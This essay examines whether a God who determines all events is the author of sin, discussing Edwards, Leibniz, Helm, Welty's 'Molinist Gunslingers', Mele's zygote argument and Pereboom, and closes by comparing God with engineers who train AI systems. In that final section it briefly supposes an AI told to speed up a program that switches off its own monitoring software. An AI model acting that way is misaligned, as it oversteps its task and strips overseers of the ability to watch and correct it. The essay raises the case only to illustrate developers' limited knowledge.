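4. God is not to blame for anything.
5. So theological determinism is false.

The first premise needs some care. A mother who takes her teenage son to a family party may be certain that he will be rude to his aunt, but nobody blames her for his rudeness. *Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* gives a similar example and answers that parents have little say in how their children respond. A God who determines everything, by contrast, could have made the boy polite, and if compatibilists are right, the boy would still have been polite freely.

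The author-of-sin objection is that determinism involves God too closely in sin, whatever good he brings out of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this from the usual problem of evil, which is about whether God has a good enough reason to allow evil. Someone can have a good reason for an act and still do wrong. A police chief who frames an innocent man to stop a riot may save lives, but he has taken part in an injustice.

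The charge can mean that God is to blame instead of Judas or, more weakly, that God is to blame as well as Judas. Daniel Whitby, an English theologian, quoted an ancient writer who had the stronger charge in mind, fearing that a doctrine of necessity would acquit sinners and "cast all the blame" on God. The argument above supports only the weaker charge, because it does not address whether Judas is to blame. To reach the stronger one, a critic must add either that people are not to blame for what God makes certain, or that any blame God bears is removed from Judas.

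### Does everyone have this problem?

Edwards replied to Whitby in *Concerning that objection against the doctrine which has been maintained*, a section near the end of *Freedom of the Will*. He begins by arguing that his opponents face the same difficulty. Whitby believed that God had withdrawn so much help from the devils that they could do only evil. He also believed that anyone who withholds the help a creature needs to avoid evil is as much the author of that evil as if he had caused it. By Whitby's own reasoning, God is the author of the devils' malice. Whitby could answer that the devils lost God's help by rebelling earlier, so their condition is a punishment, as Augustine said of fallen humanity.

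Edwards's other example is harder to answer. He lists what God had to arrange before Judas could betray Jesus. Judas had to be born at a certain time and place, stay alive, meet Jesus, feel drawn to follow him and become one of the Twelve. He had to be healthy enough to go to Jerusalem for Jesus's last Passover. He also had to see how kindly Jesus treated the woman who anointed him at Bethany, and receive a rebuke that turned him against Jesus. God knew long before Judas's birth that the betrayal would "most certainly and infallibly follow" if he arranged all this. Edwards thinks everyone who believes in foreknowledge must admit that God knew this and went ahead.

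Edwards claims too much here. He is describing middle knowledge, which open theists and believers in simple foreknowledge deny that God has. So the example is a problem for Molinists but not for all of Edwards's opponents.

Even against Molinists, the argument shows only that they face the same objection as determinists, which does not answer the objection. One of Edwards's editors complained, in a long note to this section of Edwards's text, that such answers would not satisfy anyone who wanted real evidence, and he suspected that they had not satisfied Edwards either.

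### The doer and the arranger

Edwards next asks what his critics mean by "author of sin". If they mean the person who commits the sin, he agrees that calling God this would be blasphemous. If they mean someone who permits a sin and, for good purposes, arranges events so that it is sure to follow, he accepts that God is its author, though he dislikes the phrase. He cites the Bible, where God hardens Pharaoh's heart so that he refuses to let the Israelites go. God also calls Nebuchadnezzar, the king of Babylon, his battle-axe and uses him to lay waste to the nations, and later destroys him for his wickedness in doing it.

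The distinction is sound, since God did not take the silver or give the kiss. But the numbered argument depends only on the claim that God made these acts certain, and Edwards accepts that claim. A client who hires a killer does not fire the gun, but that does not settle whether the client is guilty. Edwards still has to explain why arranging a sin is innocent.

Some of his successors have been blunter. Keathley (2018), in *Molinist Gunslingers Redux*, quotes the Calvinist writer R. C. Sproul Jr., who calls God "the culprit" for creating sin but denies that God sinned in doing so. Most Calvinists have not taken this view.

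### Darkness when the sun goes down

Edwards's third answer is that people sin only when God leaves them to themselves, so their sins are not evidence of anything bad in God. He compares God to the sun, which gives light and warmth while it is up. Darkness and frost follow when it sets, but nobody concludes that the sun itself is dark and cold.

This comparison draws on an old idea that evil is a lack of something. Newlands (2014), in *Leibniz on Privations, Limitations, and the Metaphysics of Evil*, explains the version that medieval theologians shared, in which evil is the lack of something a thing ought to have. Blindness is an evil in a goat, because goats ought to be able to see, but a rock's inability to see is not an evil. Aquinas argued that if every lack were an evil, a man would be evil for not being as strong as a lion.

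These theologians believed that God is the source of everything real, so evil would come from him if it were something real. Treating evil as a lack let them say, as Báñez did, that God causes a sinful act but not the defect in it. Suárez reasoned that a creature needs God's cooperation to act, but not to fall short.

The young Leibniz thought it ridiculous to excuse God on the grounds that sin is nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared this to a violinist taking credit for two strokes of the bow but not for the discord they make. He also saw that the excuse would work equally well for a sinner such as Judas, since nobody would have made the sin.

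In *Divine Determinism and the Author of Sin Objection* (2019), Furlong also finds the traditional reply insufficient. He suggests that determinists could instead say that a lack cannot be caused at all, because it has no being. This protects God more completely, but it also means that Judas did not cause the defect in his act. A determinist might answer that Judas is guilty because he performed the defective act, but would still have to explain why causing that act does not make God guilty too.

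The comparison with the sun is also weak because the sun cannot help setting and does not know what people will do in the dark. A man who shuts off a diver's air supply kills the diver, even though he only takes something away. Likewise, if people cannot avoid sin without God's influence, and God knows this when he withdraws it, the fact that he only withdrew it is not enough to excuse him.

Edwards also weakened the comparison himself. Keathley points out that in another book, *Original Sin*, Edwards argued that God creates the world afresh at every moment and is the only real cause of what happens in it. If that is true, God cannot leave people alone to go wrong by themselves, because without him they would not exist.

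Leibniz looked for another way to keep sin out of God's will. In the *Confessio philosophi*, a dialogue from the early 1670s, a theologian and a philosopher discuss why Judas despaired before he died. They trace the causes back and agree that the ultimate ground is God. The philosopher then suggests that God is the ground of sins as he is the ground of mathematical truths, by understanding them, not by willing them. On this view, sins belong to the harmony of the universe as discords belong to a piece of music.

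Leibniz later gave up the *Confessio*'s argument that God did not will Judas's sin because it followed from God's nature as inevitably as mathematics does. If human acts follow in that way, people are not free and God has no real choice about what to create.

### Why a governor might order evil events

Finally, Edwards answers that arranging sins is part of God's job. People's moral choices are among the most important events in the world. Edwards thinks that either wisdom or blind chance will settle them, and that a God who left them to chance would be neglecting his duty. Joseph's brothers sold him into Egypt out of malice, but God sent him there to save lives. Edwards concludes that the sale was wicked as the brothers' act and good as God's.

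Edwards also argues from God's happiness. Anyone who does not get what he truly wants is less happy. God hates sin infinitely, so if every sin went against what he wanted all things considered, he would suffer infinite pain millions of times a day. But God is perfectly happy, so Edwards infers that, all things considered, God wants people to commit the sins they do. Many Christians would sooner reject the premise that God is perfectly happy, since the Bible often describes him as grieving over what people do.

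The alternatives of wisdom and chance leave out a third possibility, that people settle their own choices. Libertarians reject Edwards's view that an undetermined choice would just be chance. Calling God a "governor" also makes his position sound more ordinary than it is. A governor who takes over a violent province has to deal with the people he finds there, and he may have to let one gang weaken another. He would be harder to excuse if he had given the gang members their violent tempers.

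Edwards admits that no one else may do what God does. A wise and good man who was certain that some sin would be for the best could rightly want it to happen. But he would have no right to arrange it, because creatures do not own the world and are not wise enough to manage it this way. So his defence depends on authority and knowledge that he thinks only God has.

### May God do evil that good may come?

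Edwards also considers the objection that God would be doing evil so that good may come, which Paul forbids. He answers that an act is evil only if it is unfitting in itself, tends to do harm or comes from a bad motive, and that God's arranging of sins meets none of these conditions. But his critics think arranging a murder is unfitting in itself, whatever its motive or results.

The philosopher Peter Byrne raises the same objection against Paul Helm, a contemporary Reformed philosopher. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Byrne takes the apostle Paul's rule to mean that some acts are so terrible that no good result could justify them. He writes that "One may not murder that good may come of it", and argues that Helm's God has planned and necessitated murders for that very reason.

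Helm (2009) replies to Byrne partly by denying that God's ordaining of events is ordinary causation. If a spark causes a fire and the fire causes a death, the spark has caused the death. Helm thinks this need not hold for God, and that God can willingly permit Judas's greed to cause the betrayal without causing the betrayal himself. Helm therefore rejects comparisons with puppeteers and hypnotists. He may be right that God acts in a way quite unlike anyone else, but he mostly says what God's action is not, so it is hard to tell why the difference should remove blame.

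Helm also distinguishes causal responsibility from personal responsibility. Too many strawberries may be responsible for his stomach ache, but nobody blames the strawberries. Other determinists blame people for their actions even though their genes helped to cause them. Helm asks why anyone should treat God's part differently and blame God but not the sinner. Byrne answers that God, unlike a gene, has beliefs and intentions, but Helm does not think Byrne has shown why this matters.

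Helm has a good point against the strong charge, because a cause behind Judas's act need not excuse Judas, whether or not the cause has intentions. But this point does not answer the weak charge. A woman who serves strawberries to a guest she knows is allergic is to blame for what happens to him. The strawberries are blameless only because they cannot deserve blame for anything. Most believers think that God, by contrast, can at least deserve praise.

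Helm replied to Byrne again in *God, compatibilism, and the authorship of sin* (2010). Steven Cowan, another compatibilist, took up his argument in the Evangelical Philosophical Society's *compatibilism and authorship of sin* (2010). Cowan assumes that people are responsible for their acts whether or not God determines them. He then compares two claims:

- God causes someone to do an evil act in order to bring about a greater good.
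- God knowingly intends and permits someone to do an evil act in order to bring about a greater good.

Cowan sees no moral difference between these and challenges libertarians to name one. He quotes Helm's remark that even a God who gives people libertarian freedom made Hitler and kept him alive, though he knew Auschwitz would follow and could have stopped it at any time.

Many libertarians would object to Cowan's wording because they do not think God intends the evil acts he permits. They can also point to cases where causing harm seems worse than allowing it, even when the aim is good. A doctor with only enough medicine for five patients may leave a sixth untreated to save them, but she may not kill the sixth to make medicine for the five, even though just as many people would live. However, the doctor did not make the sixth patient ill, whereas a God who creates Hitler and lets him gain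 the power to do great evil has done much more than leave someone untreated. The moral difference between causing and allowing therefore protects God less if he has also arranged the situation in which the evil occurs.

### A gun that fires free agents

Molina's God arranges a great deal. The philosopher Greg Welty therefore argues, in a 2016 chapter called "Molinist Gunslingers", that Molinists inherit whatever trouble Calvinists have. McNabb (2018), in *Super Mario Strikes Back*, sets out his argument roughly as follows:

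1. If God's way of bringing about events in Molinism is sufficiently like causing them, Molinists have every difficulty about the authorship of sin that Calvinists have.
2. It is sufficiently like causing them.
3. So Molinists have every difficulty about the authorship of sin that Calvinists have.

Welty supports the second premise by comparing two cases of murder. In one, a man shoots someone with an ordinary gun. He needs laws of nature that he neither made nor can change to carry the bullet to its target. In the other, the gun creates and fires Bullet Bills, grinning bullets from the Super Mario video games. Welty supposes that each has libertarian freedom and that the gunman knows what each would freely do. He fires three times, and three women die. Each Bullet Bill could have spared its victim, so each is guilty. But Welty does not see how this makes the gunman any less responsible.

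The gunman relies on facts about what free agents would do, much as Molina's God does. Welty puts Molinists close to Calvinists on this point, and Leftow's *Perfection and Providence* similarly classes standard Molinism as a kind of divine determinism, though one that gives God less control than other kinds do.

Keathley, a Molinist and a colleague of Welty's, agrees that both gunmen are guilty but thinks Welty has ignored where the evil intention comes from. Courts distinguish a sting, in which the police give a man the chance to commit a crime he already wants to commit, from entrapment, in which they put the idea into his head. In Molinism the sinner forms the evil intention, whereas a God who determines everything implants it.

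Keathley also denies that God aims at the murder as the gunman does. He compares God to Winston Churchill, who, according to some historians, knew in advance that the Germans would bomb Coventry. Churchill gave the city no special protection, because that would have revealed that the Allies were reading German coded messages.

The distinction between stings and entrapment mainly concerns the suspect's guilt and does much less to excuse the police. If officers handed a loaded gun to a man who already wanted to kill, and then watched him use it, the fact that the idea was his would not excuse them. The Coventry story helps Keathley more, because Churchill had a good reason and did not want the deaths. But Churchill had not created the bomber crews or put them in their planes, and determinists also say that God has good reasons and takes no pleasure in sin.

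Welty favours a kind of Calvinism that says God ordains everything but is not the author of sin, and that how both can be true is a mystery. Keathley thinks Molinism is morally no better than this view. He objects only when Calvinists say that God causes people's sins and then call it a mystery why God is not to blame.

McNabb accepts Welty's argument and defends Molinism in another way. He borrows Plantinga's suggestion that the best possible worlds are those in which God becomes human and dies to save sinners, so they must contain sin. McNabb adds that the story is better if the sinners leave God and return to him freely, just as a video game is better if the player can lose. Molina's God, however, knew what each person would freely do before he chose which world to create. McNabb's defense gives God a better reason to arrange a world with sin in it, but it does not reduce God's part in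 arranging it.

### Reasons, rank and ignorance

Other theologians also defend God by appealing to a greater good. John Hick thought that people become good only through struggle and temptation. Hugh McCann suggested that nobody can make an informed choice to be God's friend without having known what it is like to be his enemy. If McCann is right, God had no less harmful means to that end, because having sinned is part of what makes the choice informed. Such a reason would allow an exception to the first premise for makers who are justified in making an evil act certain. But Byrne thinks that some acts are too terrible for any such exception. It is also hard to see how Judas benefited if it would have been better for him never to have been born.

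Some theologians reply instead that God is not a moral agent, because morality consists of God's commands, which bind creatures but not God. Keathley reports a cruder version from R. K. McGregor Wright, who says that God is not accountable because he answers to nobody. But an absolute monarch also answers to nobody and can still be a tyrant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an objection that will trouble believers more. If God is above morality and so cannot deserve blame, he cannot deserve praise for his goodness either.

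Sceptical theists admit that they cannot think of a good enough reason for God to allow all the evil in the world, but they deny that this is evidence that he has none. A small child, likewise, cannot always see why her parents let a doctor hurt her. This caution about human understanding is reasonable, but it has an awkward consequence for determinists. Believers try to see events as God sees them, so if God has determined that someone will abuse a child, they must try to accept the abuse as part of his plan while also opposing it as something he hates.

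### Why blame is not a fixed sum

Even if all these defences fail and God is to blame for the betrayal, that alone does not make Judas less to blame. Each member of a lynch mob can be as guilty as someone who kills alone. Compensation is divided between those who owe it, so if a court orders two careless drivers to pay £10,000 between them, every pound that one pays is a pound the other saves. If guilt were divided in the same way, a man planning a murder could halve his guilt by bringing a friend to help, which nobody believes.

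Welty relies on this when he says that Bullet Bill's guilt does not reduce the gunman's. The reverse is also true, because they answer for different acts. Bullet Bill kills a woman, and the gunman sends him to her knowing that he will. Likewise, Judas would answer for betraying Jesus, and God for arranging the betrayal. Edwards allowed for something similar when he said that producing a wicked will would be a separate wickedness from having one.

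In an early work, Leibniz tried treating God as a judge who asks only whether the defendant acted deliberately and broke the law. Judas is guilty by this test whatever caused him to act, just as a thief may be guilty even if he grew up poor. But a human judge has not usually helped cause the crime. Leibniz also wrote that anyone who could have refrained, but who creates all the opportunities for a sin and makes the sinner want to commit it, counts as its author. The test therefore doesn't settle whether God is also to blame.

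One person's conduct can reduce another's blame only by changing the other person's situation or state of mind. A hired killer is less guilty if the client has threatened his children, because he acts out of fear. He may be innocent if the client has convinced him that the gun is loaded with blanks, because he does not know what he is doing. If the client offers him twice the usual fee, the client may be more wicked, but the killer is no less guilty. Whether God's part in the betrayal reduces Judas's blame therefore depends on how it affected his understanding and his power to choose. Some philosophers think that if Judas's choice was determined, that alone clears him completely.

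*Theological Determinism and God's Standing to Blame* argues that God is not entitled to blame people for sins he determined, even if they deserve blame, because nobody can in good faith condemn an act they wanted and deliberately brought about.

One party's guilt does not make another innocent. When a drunk driver kills a pedestrian, the driver may be to blame for choosing to drive, and the barman may also be to blame for serving him after seeing his car keys. Arguments about Judas often overlook this. Critics of determinism show that God arranged the betrayal and conclude that Judas was his victim, while defenders show that Judas betrayed Jesus willingly and conclude that God is innocent.

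## The creator as manipulator: design arguments and theological compatibilism

Anyone who sees Judas as God's victim probably suspects that God manipulated him. Philosophers have a similar worry about determinism in general. Fischer's *The Zygote Argument remixed* quotes a well-known example that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 2006. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, and she knows its laws and its present state. From these she works out how to combine the atoms of a zygote, or fertilised egg, so that it will grow into a man whose act brings the event about. Thirty years later the man, Ernie, thinks the matter over, judges that the act is best and does it. He is sane and self-controlled, and nobody has forced any attitude on him.

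Mele leaves the act open, so suppose that Ernie sells a friend's secret to a blackmailer, and that Diana made him because she wanted the friend ruined. Mele's argument then runs roughly as follows:

1. Because of the way Diana made his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie is not free and is not responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, Ernie's zygote does not differ significantly from any normal zygote in a deterministic universe.
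3. So if determinism is true, nobody is free or responsible.

Mele does not accept the conclusion himself, because he is undecided about the first step.

### Putting God in Diana's place

If God determines everything, he can easily play Diana's role. For example, he could want someone to hand Jesus over, know what sort of man would do it, and create Judas to be that man. Visala (2022), in *How Might Experimental Philosophy and Ethics Help to Solve the Problem*, makes a similar comparison using Pharaoh. In Exodus, God seems to interfere directly when he hardens Pharaoh's heart. Visala imagines a second version in which God never interferes, but has arranged Pharaoh's character, history and surroundings so that Pharaoh is certain to refuse Moses.

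Visala reports that people in surveys blame manipulated agents less, but researchers disagree about why. Some think respondents suspect that the agent's mind is damaged, while others think respondents object because the ultimate explanation for the act lies outside the agent.

The theologian Guillaume Bignon denies that God is like Diana. In his view, God creates a world in which people act rationally and willingly, without meddling with anyone's genes or thoughts. This distinguishes God from a hypnotist better than from Diana, who also leaves Ernie alone once she has made him. And if God determines the whole history of the world, he also determines what is in every zygote, as Diana does with Ernie's.

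Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, asks what is supposed to excuse Ernie. If determinism alone excuses him, Diana is irrelevant, and the first step will persuade only people who already think that determinism excuses everyone. If determinism excuses him only in combination with Diana's design, the second step fails, because nobody designed ordinary people and so they lack part of Ernie's excuse.

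Kearns's argument is a good defence of human responsibility in a godless deterministic world. It helps theological determinists much less, because they believe that God designed everyone. If design together with determinism excuses Ernie, it excuses Judas and everybody else. Theological determinists who want to maintain that people are blameworthy must therefore show either that Ernie is responsible or that God's way of determining people differs from Diana's.

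### Responsible all the same

Baker (2003), in *Why Christians Should Not Be Libertarians*, holds that a person can be responsible even if God or nature caused his will, though not if someone coerced or physically manipulated him. She offers four conditions that are together enough to make someone responsible for willing an act:

1. He wills it.
2. He wants to will it.
3. He wills it because he wants to will it.
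4. He would still have willed it even if he had known where his wanting to will it came from.

A gambler who hates his own craving fails the second condition. Baker's example of someone who meets all four is Bobby Frank Cherry, a white supremacist who helped bomb a church in Birmingham, Alabama, in 1963, killing four black girls. She supposes that Cherry wanted to be moved by his racism, and that he would have been just as proud of the bombing if he had known that his upbringing had caused him to will it. It seems obvious to her that he was responsible. She also denies that such a person is a puppet, because the causes of his act work through his deliberation rather than bypassing it. She thinks it makes no difference whether those causes are natural or divine.

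Diana does not coerce Ernie or tamper with him once he exists, and he probably meets the first three conditions. Whether he meets the fourth depends on what he would do if he learned about Diana before selling the secret. If he would still sell it, he is responsible by Baker's test, but if he would refuse, the question stays open, because Baker claims only that the four conditions are sufficient for responsibility. Judas returned the silver because he had betrayed an innocent man, not because he had learned where his greed came from, so the Gospels do not show whether he would have met the fourth condition.

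The fourth condition excludes some people whose wills depend on their not knowing where those wills came from. But it cannot show that a person is independent of his maker, because Diana could have designed Ernie not to care where his will came from. Baker would probably not object, since she cares whether a person is satisfied with being the kind of person he is. Edwards would have agreed with her, because he judged a vice by its nature rather than its cause.

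Talbott (2008), in *Why Christians Should Not Be Determinists*, objects that if God determines every act of will, God is the ultimate cause of sin, which orthodox theology has always denied. He raises this objection instead of disputing the four conditions one by one. He also asks why Christians should accept blame for their sins when they take no credit for their virtues. He quotes the theologian Bruce Ware, who holds that people who reject Christ are fully responsible because they do what they most want, while those who accept Christ cannot boast because God opened their hearts. But they too did what they most wanted, so Talbott sees no reason why God should take the credit for causing a good will but not the blame for causing a bad one.

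Baker holds that no human will plays any part in bringing about salvation, so she could say that the question of credit does not arise there. Talbott replies that a changed heart shapes later choices, and the question of credit arises again for each of them. She could answer more directly that credit, like blame, is not a fixed sum. A pianist deserves applause for playing well even if her teacher deserves some too. But then Baker would have to let the saints take some credit for their virtue, which Augustine did not allow.

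Fischer defends Ernie's responsibility by changing the story of his origins. John and Mary use contraception, but Mary becomes pregnant anyway, and their son Ernie grows up in a deterministic world to perform the same act. Fischer thinks that if determinism leaves room for responsibility at all, the failed contraception doesn't affect whether Ernie is responsible. He then gradually changes the parents' intentions. In one version they want a child, in the next they want a particular sort of child, and in the last they conceive him when they do because they believe this will lead him to perform that act. To Fischer, none of these changes seems to affect Ernie's responsibility for what he does thirty years later.

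A critic may reply that hopeful parents lack Diana's knowledge. Fischer's second example avoids this objection. At a fertility clinic, a robot with no thoughts or plans installs a zygote in Mary while she sleeps. In another version, everything else is the same, but Diana slips into the clinic and installs the zygote herself, knowing what will come of it and wanting it to happen. Fischer does not see why Ernie should be responsible in one case but not the other.

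Fischer claims only that Mele's argument does not settle whether determinism rules out responsibility. Someone who starts with Diana's case will probably excuse Ernie and then excuse everyone else in a deterministic world. Someone who starts with John and Mary's case will probably hold Ernie responsible and then hold him responsible in Diana's case too. Mele's argument gives no reason to start with one case rather than the other. So Fischer has not shown that Judas is to blame if God determined what he did, and a believer who thinks Judas is to blame still needs an independent argument for compatibilism.

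Cyr, in *Natural Compatibilists Should Be Theological Compatibilists*, goes further by asking how much control the agent has. He imagines a small boy who is tempted to snatch his sister's toy but decides not to, and supposes this is the first act for which the boy is responsible. The boy had no control over the character that led to that decision. An exact duplicate whose character came from neuroscientists would have just as much control over the decision. Cyr concludes that anyone who holds the first boy responsible in a deterministic world must also hold the second responsible, and must say the same of people whom God determines.

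This argument is hard to resist for anyone who already thinks that determined people can be responsible. Others will find its conclusion difficult to accept. Cyr quotes Patrick Todd, who doubts that a man's "raw deal" at the hands of manipulators could be irrelevant to what he deserves. Cyr answers, following Michael McKenna, that people are also transformed without their consent in ordinary life, as when someone who never wanted children is overwhelmed by love for a newborn. That makes the conclusion less strange, but nobody planned the parent's change of heart, and Todd is bothered by the planning.

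### An author and her characters

McCann (2005), in *The Author of Sin?*, agrees that God determines what people do but denies that he does anything to them. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCann compares God to a novelist, who creates her characters and their actions together. In McCann's phrase, "she only makes them doing it". Similarly, God made Judas going to the chief priests in a single act, rather than first making him and then pushing him towards them. McCann therefore thinks that people can be free if God determines their acts, but not if nature does.

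A hypnotist needs an existing person to work on, whereas God creates the person. Diana is harder to distinguish from God, because Ernie did not exist when she acted either. Mele, quoted by Kearns, says that strictly speaking she does not manipulate Ernie, since nobody can manipulate something that does not yet exist. If people still worry about Ernie, they must be worried about something other than interference.

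One possibility is that the causes of Ernie's act are outside his control. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection to McCann. People who think natural determinism rules out freedom usually point out that nobody controls the distant past. But nobody controls God's will either, so the same reasoning should apply to divine determinism too.

Novels are also a poor example for someone defending blame. Audiences condemn Iago for ruining Othello, but they would not have taken Shakespeare seriously if he had walked on stage to punish Iago for it. Visala mentions the philosopher Sarah Buss, who objects to manipulators because they treat other people as tools, and he compares this to how an author treats a character in her story. McCann uses almost the same comparison to argue that God leaves people free.

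Kathryn Tanner holds that nothing can hinder or divert what God brings about, but that people still have a strong libertarian freedom, because God does not act as one more cause inside the world. Thomas Tracy poses a dilemma for such views. If the way God determines events is nothing like ordinary causation, nobody knows what it means to say that God determines them, but if it is something like ordinary causation, theologians have to answer the usual arguments about determinism and freedom.

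Kittle (2022), in *God is (Probably) a Cause among Causes*, makes a related complaint about theologians who say that God is a cause only in an analogous sense. He does not object to analogies as such. For example, people call an apple healthy because it helps to make them healthy, so it is clear why a healthy person must be alive but a healthy apple need not be. Theologians call God a cause for much the same reason they call people causes, to credit him with control over what happens. They keep that implication but drop the awkward ones, such as that an event wholly due to one cause is not also wholly due to another. Kittle calls this special pleading unless they can explain why some implications hold and others do not.

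Neither Tracy nor Kittle is writing about McCann's novelist in particular. McCann escapes part of Kittle's complaint because he says what is special about God's action, which is that God makes the person and the deed together. But he still needs a reason to think that this makes Judas free. If one maker produces a greedy man and another produces a greedy man in the act of taking silver, it is hard to see why the second man would be freer than the first.

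### Determined by nature but not by another's will

Turner (2013), in *Compatibilism and the Free Will Defense*, uses Diana's case to compare two women, Anna and Betty, who each rob a bank in a deterministic world. Their lives are identical in every detail, but Diana arranged Betty's beginnings to bring about the robbery, whereas nobody arranged Anna's. Turner describes a compatibilist who can blame Anna and excuse Betty because acting freely, on this view, depends partly on history, as being a Rembrandt does. A perfect copy of a Rembrandt is still a forgery because someone else painted it.

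Turner calls this view independent compatibilism. Its main principle is that a person does not act freely if someone else arranges matters to get him to do the act, knowing that the arrangement will determine him to do it. An act determined by bad weather, genes or a rough childhood can still be free, because these causes have no intentions.

The compatibilist philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the view some support. As Talbott reports, Dennett holds that "the past does not control us" as a purposeful agent might, because nothing in the past foresees our acts and plans for them. But he concedes that a superhuman intelligence could control us in that way and take away our autonomy. Autonomy may not be the same as responsibility, however. A soldier who lets his commander run his life has little autonomy but may still be to blame for a massacre.

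Turner's principle is a problem for anyone who believes that God planned Judas's betrayal of Jesus. If God determined Judas's act by arranging the world in order to bring it about, Judas did not act freely and is not to blame. The same goes for good acts. If God chooses a deterministic world because it would contain only kind and honest people, their kindness and honesty are not free. Turner welcomes this result because it allows a compatibilist to say, as libertarians do, that God may have to put up with some evil if he wants free creatures.

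The drawback is that God then seems unable to look after the people he makes. If he cannot choose a world because of how people will behave in it, he might end up with one in which they torture babies for fun. Turner replies that God could still make good behaviour likely. He uses the Bohmian interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which particles have exact positions and a wavefunction governs how they move. The wavefunction and the starting positions together determine everything that follows. God could choose a wavefunction that makes good behaviour likely but leave the starting positions to chance. People's acts would then be determined, but God would not have chosen the arrangement that determines them.

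Turner offers this only as a coherent possibility. A God who works this way can improve the odds of a good history without guaranteeing one, much as the God of open theism can. Many believers in providence want more than that, and Calvinists want far more. If such a God also knew how each chance event would turn out, he could not use that knowledge to get particular acts from people without making those acts unfree.

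Turner's principle also has an odd consequence. Under it, Judas's betrayal can be free if God chooses a deterministic world for its music, knowing that the world also contains the betrayal, but not if God chooses the same world for the sake of the betrayal. Judas's thoughts and circumstances are the same in both cases, so his guilt seems to depend on God's reason for choosing the world, which Judas could never discover.

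Cyr objects that Turner's principle does not explain why Betty is unfree. She has exactly as much control over the robbery as Anna, so if one is to blame, the other should be too. Katherin Rogers, a libertarian whom Cyr quotes, imagines a series of universes in which God causes someone to commit a murder by less and less direct means. In the last, God arranges everything at the start and then disappears. Rogers finds it hard to see how that differs, for the murderer, from a deterministic universe that never had a God. Turner's comparison with Rembrandt shows that history can matter to what a thing is, but a painting's history matters because people care who painted it. It is less clear why they should care in the same way who wanted Betty to rob the bank.

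### Guilt without desert

Derk Pereboom accepts the conclusion that Mele left open. He argues for it with four cases, which Cyr summarises, about Plum's murder of White, the killing that Climenhaga and Rubio also use against Molinism. In each case something different ensures the murder:

1. Neuroscientists make Plum reason more selfishly at the crucial moment.
2. Neuroscientists program him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly.
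3. His community trains him to reason selfishly.
4. Ordinary deterministic causes make him reason selfishly.

Pereboom thinks that Plum is not responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next is relevant. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and that neither is anyone else in a deterministic world. A compatibilist can argue in the opposite direction, starting with an ordinary murderer who is to blame in the fourth case and concluding that Plum is also to blame in the first. The result is the same kind of stalemate that Fischer finds in Mele's argument.

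Pereboom's conclusion concerns only basic desert, or deserving praise and blame simply for what one did. He thinks much of religious life can do without it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allows that acts can still be good or bad, and that a person can feel guilt when he sees he has failed to live by his own principles. On this view, to forgive someone is to stop treating what he did as a reason to remain at odds with him, and God can command, judge, reward and punish to form people's characters.

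Ernie could therefore see that he had treated his friend badly, feel sick about it and try to repair the damage. The friend could forgive him, but could not say that Ernie deserves to suffer for it. Critics doubt that repentance and a real resolve to change are possible without basic desert or the kind of control that Pereboom denies people have. Pereboom has a fair answer about resolve, since a man can decide to change his habits because they hurt people, whoever gave him those habits. Repentance is harder for Pereboom to explain, because a penitent usually thinks not only that he has a fault to correct but also that he could justly have been punished.

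The view also leaves little room for a final punishment. A father may send his son to bed early to teach him something, but that reason would not justify keeping the boy there forever. If Judas's punishment could not improve him or anyone else, Pereboom's God would have no reason to inflict it. Some Christians would welcome this. Baker and Talbott both favour the idea that God eventually saves everyone, though Baker still thinks people can deserve blame.

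### Which answers need a divine maker?

Baker's conditions would apply equally to a neuroscientist's creation and to God's, because they concern the agent's will and not who produced it. The same is true of Fischer's and Cyr's arguments, in which the designer could be a goddess or a team of neuroscientists. McCann's defence works only for a maker who brings an agent and its acts into being together, so it does not cover a scientist who builds an agent and then releases it.

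Turner's principle covers any designer who knowingly determines an act because they want it to happen. Few makers other than God know enough to do this. A mother who sends her son to a strict school hoping he will become honest may influence him strongly, but she does not know that she has determined any particular honest act. On Turner's view, a less knowledgeable maker therefore gives the agent less of an excuse. Pereboom's denial of desert does not depend on who the maker is or whether there is one, since nobody designs Plum in the fourth case. But the defence of God's punishing people to form their characters assumes that he knows the punishment will do some good, whereas other makers can only hope it will.

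A designer's presence can tempt us to excuse an agent without asking what the designer took away from him. Carolina Sartorio, whose suggestion Cyr reports, compares this to a firing squad, in which each soldier may feel less responsible because the others are shooting too, even though their shots do not reduce his responsibility for his own. Similarly, thinking about Diana may make Ernie seem less guilty than he is. We can compare him with a second Ernie who has exactly the same mind and history but was conceived in the ordinary way. Anyone who would blame the second Ernie has to explain why Diana's plans should excuse the first, and anyone who would excuse both is relying on determinism rather than on Diana.

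## What changes when the maker is an engineering team

When Diana made Ernie's zygote, she knew exactly what he would do thirty years later. People who train AI systems know far less about what they make, and they differ from God in other ways that affect how much blame they deserve. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose the examples and the goals, and a training program gradually adjusts the numbers until the system's responses score well. Nobody writes the responses or sets the individual numbers.

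### Six assumptions about God

Theologians disagree about God's part in Judas's betrayal, but most assume that God knows everything, can do anything possible, made the world from nothing and keeps it going, has a single will, is perfectly good, and has authority over the moral law. A team that trains an AI system lacks all six attributes, though it comes closer to some than to others.

Engineers learn how a system behaves mainly by testing it. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the character that the AI company Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to have. They concede that training is difficult and that Claude may not always behave as they intend. They promise to report where it doesn't in places such as system cards, which describe what developers learned about a model before its release.

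But engineers may find such a difference and still be unable to explain it. Suppose they ask an AI system to make a program run faster, and it switches off the software that monitors the AI. Their records may show every step the system took but not whether it misread the request or was trying to avoid being watched.

A team can know that its system sometimes misbehaves without knowing when it will or why. Madero (2025), in *The algorithm and the almighty*, asks what still separates God's omniscience from algorithms that predict human behaviour well. One difference is that the algorithms give only probabilities, and engineers often lack even reliable probabilities for their own systems.

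An engineering team's power is limited too, but the kind of limit matters. A builder who says he could not have made a bridge stronger may mean that nobody knew how, or that he would have missed his deadline. Only the first excuse resembles Leibniz's appeal to eternal truths that God cannot change. No known method gives an AI system exactly the character its engineers want, but the engineers can usually spend longer on it, limit what it can do, or decide not to release it.

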